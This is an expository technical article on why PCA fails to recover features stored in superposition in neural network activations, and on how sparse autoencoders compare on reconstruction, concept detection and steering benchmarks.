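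PCA still has the lower average error on the training data, because it preserves the spread of each cluster along the line. If the clusters are very tight, the difference is tiny, and training could plausibly stop at either solution. The two results are compatible because a nonlinear hidden layer can change what an autoencoder is useful for without bringing its average error below PCA's. If the output units are nonlinear too, Bourlard and Kamp's result no longer applies, and the average error can fall below PCA's.

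### Nonlinear layers after the bottleneck

The limit disappears if the decoder's outputs can lie on a curved surface. Kramer's *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks* presents a network with such a decoder as a way to find nonlinear relationships that PCA misses. The network has five layers, with the bottleneck in the middle and a nonlinear layer on each side.

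If x_1 is uniform between −1 and 1 and x_2 = x_1², the two features have zero correlation, so PCA with one hidden unit keeps x_1 and loses all the variance of x_2, which is 0.089. A decoder that can compute a square can reproduce both features exactly from x_1 alone. This improvement over PCA doesn't require sparsity, and it isn't superposition, because one number determines both features.

Malthouse's *Limitations of Nonlinear PCA as performed with Generic Neural Networks* shows that Kramer's decoder defines a curve or surface through the data and that the encoder assigns each input a position on it. The encoder is continuous, so it can't always choose the nearest position. In the example, the point (0, 1) is equally close to two points on the parabola, one on each arm. As an input moves from left to right past (0, 1), the nearest point jumps from one arm to the other, which a continuous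 encoder can't do.

### ReLUs in both places

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with a ReLU on the hidden layer as well as the output:

- h = ReLU(Wx)
- x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

The hidden ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the hidden space changes the outputs, and individual units can be meaningful. In networks with ten features and five hidden units, features aligned with individual units. On dense data, each unit represented a single feature. As the data became sparser, more units represented several features, and some networks contained both single-feature and multi-feature units.

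In the sparse networks, a feature typically corresponded to a set of units. In a hand-built example of such a code, five units form ten different pairs, and each of ten features has its own pair. Every feature has a weight of 1 to both of its units, and every output has a bias of −1. When one feature is fully active, its own output is 2 − 1 = 1. Features that share one unit with it get 1 − 1 = 0, and those that share none get −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. A feature at half strength or less also has an output of 0, so the code loses weak activations.

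The hidden ReLU has no effect on this code because the hidden values are never negative. Elhage and colleagues consider this a significant weakness of the model. When the task is to copy the input, the hidden ReLU can only restrict what the network stores, so training leads to a code that the ReLU leaves unchanged where possible.

An antipodal pair in one hidden unit illustrates the problem. With W = (1, −1), the hidden unit computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2), which is zero whenever only feature 2 is active. The network has lost that feature before the decoder begins. A hidden bias of 1 prevents this:

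h = ReLU(1 + x_1 − x_2) = 1 + x_1 − x_2,

because the sum is never negative when both features lie between 0 and 1. Output biases of −1 and 1 then remove the added constant, leaving ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). These are exactly the outputs of the antipodal pair without a hidden ReLU.

If the inputs are bounded, the same trick works for any W, so a two-ReLU network with a hidden bias can always do at least as well as the ReLU-output network. Elhage and colleagues report that networks with a hidden bias learn a positive one. Without a hidden bias, a network with enough features imitates its effect by averaging over many features.

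A hidden ReLU becomes useful when the target is a nonlinear function of the input. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 100 features and 40 hidden units to output the absolute value of each feature, with active values between −1 and 1. The best a linear network can do is output averages, because x and |x| are uncorrelated when positive and negative values are equally likely. Two hidden ReLU units can compute |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On sufficiently sparse data, the networks represented more features than they had hidden units, even though this method needs two units per feature.

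### How much better than a ReLU can an output function be?

In a wide network with many equal features, each output receives its own feature plus noise-like interference, x_i + ν_i. Cowsik and colleagues claim that replacing the ReLU with any other function applied to each output separately would improve the loss by at most a constant factor. They extend the claim to decoders that select which outputs to keep, such as one that keeps only the k largest.

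Their argument starts from the best possible guess. Given the sum x_i + ν_i, the guess with the lowest squared error is the average value of x_i among all inputs that produce that sum. Even this guess has an error on active features of at least some constant times the noise variance, because different values of x_i can produce the same sum. Features are active with probability p, and the noise variance is roughly proportional to pn/m when features are sparse and m is much smaller than n. The loss per feature is therefore at least a constant times

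p² n/m.

For the ReLU, Cowsik and colleagues prove an upper bound proportional to

(p² n/m) ln(1/p).

These bounds differ by a factor of ln(1/p), which is 5.3 at p = 0.005 and 13.8 at p = one in a million. The "constant factor" in the paper's abstract is therefore stronger than the proof supports. The safer claim, made in the paper's derivation, is that the bounds agree up to logarithmic factors.

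A function that outputs zero below a threshold and the full value above it would avoid the distortion that the ReLU network's negative bias causes in active features. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, 1,000 hidden units and p = 0.005, the ReLU network's loss was about 0.0002 per feature. A decoder given the list of active features, which returned x_i + ν_i for those and zero for the rest, would still have a loss of about 0.00007 per feature, about a third of the ReLU network's.

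Compressed-sensing algorithms avoid this limit by decoding all the features together. The interference on one output comes from other features, so a decoder that has estimated those features can subtract their contribution, which a function of a single output cannot do.

### One-bit hidden units and better decoders

Kögler and colleagues tested several decoders on the sparse Gaussian data described earlier, always with hidden units that store only signs. They proved that with a linear decoder, training proceeds as if the data were not sparse. Their proof treats sparsity as a random mask that sets some features to zero. It shows that in a large network the mask's effect on training is close to its average effect, which is the same as for data without a mask.

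The result was similar for photographs of dogs. The researchers transformed the pixels so that they were uncorrelated and had equal variance, then set each resulting value to zero with probability 0.7. The trained network's error matched the formula for dense Gaussian data.

They then applied one function f to every output of the linear decoder:

f(z) = α_1 z + α_2 tanh(α_3 z),

where training chooses the three constants along with the weights. The tanh function is S-shaped and keeps the sign of its input, so f can handle negative features, which a ReLU would erase. On sparse Gaussian data, the trained weights still formed a rotation, as on dense data, but the error was lower.

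To explain the improvement, Kögler and colleagues proved a formula for large networks whose encoder is a random rotation, cut down to m rows when m is smaller than n. With r = m/n, each output before f is applied behaves like the original feature multiplied by r√(2/π), plus Gaussian noise with variance r(1 − 2r/π). The best f maps each output to the average feature value given that output. On sparse data, it pulls small outputs toward zero, since they are probably noise, and shrinks large ones less.

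The table gives the error when m is a quarter of n and p = 0.1, using this formula for the last row.

| Hidden units | Decoder | Error, as a share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | Linear | 84% |
| Real numbers | Linear (PCA) | 75% |
| Signs | Linear, then the best f | about 70% |

Hidden units that hold one bit each do better than PCA with real-valued hidden units when the right function f follows the linear decoder. The two sign networks differ only in f, so the advantage over PCA must come from f.

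Kögler and colleagues reduced the error further with a three-layer decoder modeled on the iterative algorithm RI-GAMP. The decoder estimates the features, passes the estimate back through the encoder's weights, and corrects the estimate using the result and the stored signs. With 500 features and p = 0.3, its error was close to the lowest possible for an encoder that is a random rotation. An ordinary fully connected deep decoder did no better than a linear decoder followed by f, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training the deep decoder.

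### Scoring only the active features

The loss also matters. If each training example has one target feature and the loss is the squared error on that feature's output alone, errors on the other outputs don't affect the loss.

If the loss ignores the outputs for inactive features, the task is trivial when only one feature is active. A linear network with one hidden unit and W = (1, 1, …, 1) returns that feature at the right strength, however many features there are. It has zero loss, even though it returns the same value on every other output and so its output doesn't show which feature is active.

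The task is harder if weak background features are present. Suppose a network has two hidden units and 100 features, one of which is the target, with a value uniform between 0 and 1. Each of the other 99 features is present with probability 0.95 and has a value between 0 and 0.1. These features interfere with the target's output, so the network can lower its loss by spreading its vectors out.

The ordinary linear loss multiplies feature benefit and interference by the same variance, so storing more than m features never lowers the loss. Here the target has a variance of 0.083 and each background feature has a variance of 0.0009, which gives benefit about 90 times more weight than interference. A network that keeps two features and outputs the average for the rest has a loss of about 0.082. Spacing all 100 vectors evenly around a circle, with the best length and bias, reduces the loss to about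 0.029 without any activation function.

Eckart and Young's theorem doesn't apply, because the weight on each output now changes from one input to the next. The lower loss comes with false outputs on inactive features. If the 100 vectors have length 1 and only one feature is fully active, each neighboring feature gets an output of 0.998. The squared errors on the 99 inactive outputs total 49, while a network that returned all zeros would have a total squared error of 1.

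Someone who only wants to know which feature is active could pick the largest output. But this is a nonlinear operation, and it picks the wrong feature here if a neighboring vector is just 0.2% longer than the correct one. In an informal experiment with these settings, the trained network learned a direction for all 100 features, but when each feature was presented alone, its own output was the largest for only 31 of them.

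Whether this loss is a fair model depends on how a later layer uses the outputs. If it uses all of them, it would receive dozens of false signals. A layer that reliably picks out the strongest output could still work despite the false signals, but it would then be doing the filtering that the ReLU does in the original model.

### When the PCA limit holds

An autoencoder with m hidden units cannot have a lower loss than PCA if it meets two conditions:

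1. The loss is the squared error on all n features in every input.
2. The decoder is affine, so each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant.

The loss can include fixed importance weights, but the comparison is then with PCA on the rescaled data. The encoder can be any function, and the weights can be tied or untied. The features can be sparse or dense, and correlated or independent, as long as their variances are finite.

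Violating one of these conditions makes a lower loss possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, if the data are Gaussian and the encoder is linear, the average of each feature given the hidden values is an affine function of those values, so the best decoder of any kind is affine and the best autoencoder is still PCA.

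## What this means for finding features in activations

Someone studying a language model sees only its hidden vectors, also called activations, and has to infer the features from them. PCA can reproduce every hidden vector perfectly and still miss the features if the network stores them in superposition.

### PCA on the toy network's hidden layer

The toy network's hidden vector is h = Wx. If the features are independent and all have variance σ², the covariance matrix of h, which is all that PCA uses, is

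σ² W W^T.

When one hidden unit stores two features as an antipodal pair, h = x_1 − x_2. PCA returns the single axis, which holds both features. A principal direction has no sign, since u and −u describe the same axis, so the result doesn't show that positive and negative values stand for different features. A researcher could easily mistake the pair for one property with two extremes, such as temperature.

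If a second hidden unit stores a third feature by itself, the variances along the two axes are 2σ² and σ². PCA then finds both axes, but it still returns two directions for three features. It ranks the shared axis first only because two features add to the variance there.

PCA does worse on the pentagon. With five unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart, W W^T is 2.5 times the identity matrix, and lengthening the vectors equally only changes the multiple. The variance is therefore the same in every direction, and any two perpendicular axes are equally good principal directions. In a finite sample, the axes PCA returns depend on chance, and another sample gives different ones. Even if the first axis pointed along one feature, the second would be 18 degrees away from the nearest of the others.

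A plot of the hidden vectors would clearly show the five directions, which can't be recovered from the covariance matrix. At p = 0.05, 90% of the nonzero inputs have exactly one active feature, so most points lie on five rays that form a star.

PCA on m hidden units returns at most m directions, all at right angles to each other. It therefore cannot list 400 features stored in 30 dimensions, or return both of two features whose vectors are 72 degrees apart. If some features vary more than others, the principal directions are no longer arbitrary, but most of them are still mixtures of several features.

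### How a sparse autoencoder differs

The usual response is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the hidden vectors of the first. It approximates each hidden vector as

h ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + c,

where the d_j are learned directions, c is a constant, and the numbers z_j are the SAE's own hidden units, called latents. There are more latents than h has dimensions, often 16 to 64 times as many, but only a few are non-zero for any one input. The encoder is usually a linear map followed by a ReLU, and the decoder is affine. The PCA limit doesn't apply because the SAE has no bottleneck. Instead, the loss adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' magnitudes, or the encoder keeps only the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero (a TopK SAE).

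The pentagon shows why sparsity helps. An SAE with one latent for each feature direction can reproduce a hidden vector of length 1 on any of the five rays with a single latent equal to 1. An SAE that used two perpendicular axes could also reproduce every vector exactly, but it would need four latents, one for each end of each axis, because latents can't be negative. If one axis lies along a feature, the values of these latents add up to 1.26 on average over the five rays, so the sparsity penalty is lower with the five feature directions.

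*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) explains that this design assumes features are directions in hidden space and that the network may store them in superposition. It also describes an early experiment in which SAEs accurately recovered known features from synthetic vectors when the sparsity penalty was well tuned.

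### Reconstruction with 64 numbers

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared PCA with TopK SAEs on the middle layers of several language models, allowing each method 64 non-zero numbers per hidden vector. In many of these models, a few extremely large values put most of the variance along a single direction, which accounts for 97% of it in GPT-2. Any method that captures this direction gets an excellent overall score, so Delisle and Tan also measured the error on the remaining variance. For GPT-2, whose hidden vectors have 768 dimensions, the results were:

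| Method | Remaining variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| The same 64 principal components for every input | 54.5% |
| The 64 largest principal components for each input | 36.2% |
| SAE with 64 active latents out of 3,072 | 14.1% |

The SAE is clearly better, but about 45% of its advantage over ordinary PCA comes from choosing different components for different inputs, which works even with perpendicular directions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar result with two sets of vectors that summarize satellite data. Choosing 16 principal components separately for each pixel closed 50% and 67% of the gap between PCA and an SAE.

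The same number of coefficients can also carry different amounts of information. Reconstructing a vector from the latents requires knowing which 64 of the 3,072 are active, which takes about seven extra bits per active latent. Ordinary PCA always uses the same components, so it doesn't need these extra bits.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the opposite problem. It includes a PCA baseline that keeps every component, so it reconstructs hidden vectors perfectly but uses nearly all its components on every input. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that is about 2,300 active components, compared with 20 to 1,000 for the SAEs. Comparing reconstruction errors is therefore meaningful only if we also know how many components are active.

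### Detecting and steering concepts

Good reconstruction matters less if the directions aren't useful. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether single directions can detect a concept in text and steer a model toward writing about it. The tests used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Another language model rated the steered output from 0 to 2.

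| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between hidden vectors | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Difference in means subtracts the average hidden vector of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. The resulting direction detected concepts far better than the SAE latents with existing labels, and also steered better. Ordinary PCA did worse than those latents on both tasks. A variant that applies PCA to normalized differences between random pairs of hidden vectors was slightly better than the SAE latents at detection, but not at steering.

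The comparison gave PCA more information than the SAEs. PCA used the first principal direction of hidden vectors from texts that contained the concept, while the SAE latent was chosen only by its automatically generated label. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the SAEs' own label lists, which might favor the SAEs. They attribute the SAEs' poor results at least partly to bad labels. Choosing the latent from labeled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which supports this explanation, but it didn't improve steering.

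In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give a partial rebuttal. They selected and labeled latents with a different supervised procedure and report steering close to that of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in the original benchmark. The low steering scores therefore reflect how researchers choose latents as well as what the SAE has learned. But their procedure needs labels, so it loses some of the appeal of SAEs, which can be trained without them.

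SAEBench's results are also mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and found that simpler baselines beat them on several tasks. But when they classified texts using a single number, SAE latents did much better than individual coordinates of the hidden vector. Difference in means and similar methods also need someone to name the concept in advance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out that a baseline classifier finds one direction for its task, while an SAE can split the same information into several latents that a researcher can inspect. Some of those latents were spurious or wrongly labeled.

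### Why good SAE scores don't confirm the toy model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a successful SAE is evidence that a network stores features as the toy model does. They used synthetic data in which superposition is certain, with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity.

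An SAE can reconstruct activations much better than PCA without finding the true feature directions. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance. Twenty principal components would explain only about a quarter, because the variance is nearly the same in every direction. But one of those three SAE types recovered just 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as recovered if a latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When frequencies varied widely, as they probably do in language, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

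On Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed some weights at random values or kept them close to those values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for classifying texts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This still leaves room to learn, because in so many dimensions a direction can meet that limit and reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. Even so, the close scores show that these tests can't distinguish well between learned and partly random directions.

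The sparsity penalty can also distort features that an SAE does find. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, which arises when one property implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" would both be active on a text about pigs. The SAE can instead learn "pig" and "mammal except pig", with the pig latent also supplying the mammal direction, so that only one latent is active. This reconstructs just as well, but the second latent is inactive on pigs, where a researcher would expect a mammal latent to be active.

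*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reproduces the gap between reconstruction and feature quality on larger synthetic datasets with correlated and hierarchical features. One type of SAE with a more flexible encoder lowered its reconstruction error by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

When a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well, sparse combinations of its learned directions approximate those activations. Other sets of directions might do so equally well, and the researcher chooses the number of latents. Good reconstruction therefore does not prove that a real network stores features as the toy model does, even if the latents are readable.

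### Where PCA is still the right tool

PCA works well when one direction has far more variance than any other, unlike in the pentagon, where variance is the same in every direction. GPT-2's activations have such a dominant direction. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs trained from different random starts divide it among different sets of latents, because many combinations of latents can add up to it. They ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the language model's predictions. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no close match in another training run.

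PCA identifies this direction unambiguously. Delisle and Tan used PCA to remove the direction before training the SAE, then added the direction back to the output afterward. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error on the remaining variance also fell by 33.9%.

A second use depends on the "local almost-orthogonal basis" in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, where features that occur together had nearly perpendicular vectors. They suggest that if real networks do the same, researchers could assume there is little superposition within a narrow set of inputs, such as pictures of animals, and use PCA there with confidence.

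Even then, PCA would reliably find only the subspace that the group occupies. It can find the individual features only if their variances also differ clearly. In the toy network's correlated sets, every feature has the same variance once the set is active, so the principal directions are again arbitrary. PCA also becomes less accurate when the feature vectors are not quite at right angles. If two independent features have vectors 80 degrees apart and the first has twice the variance of the second, the principal directions are off by about 9 degrees for the first and 19 for the second.

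This ambiguity doesn't matter if the researcher is looking for a plane rather than individual directions. Prieto and colleagues used PCA to plot the circle of months in their text autoencoder, where words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they accompany. The circle looks the same whichever axes PCA chooses within its plane. But the researchers already knew which vectors stood for months. In a language model, a researcher would first have to find those vectors by another method before PCA could show how they are arranged.
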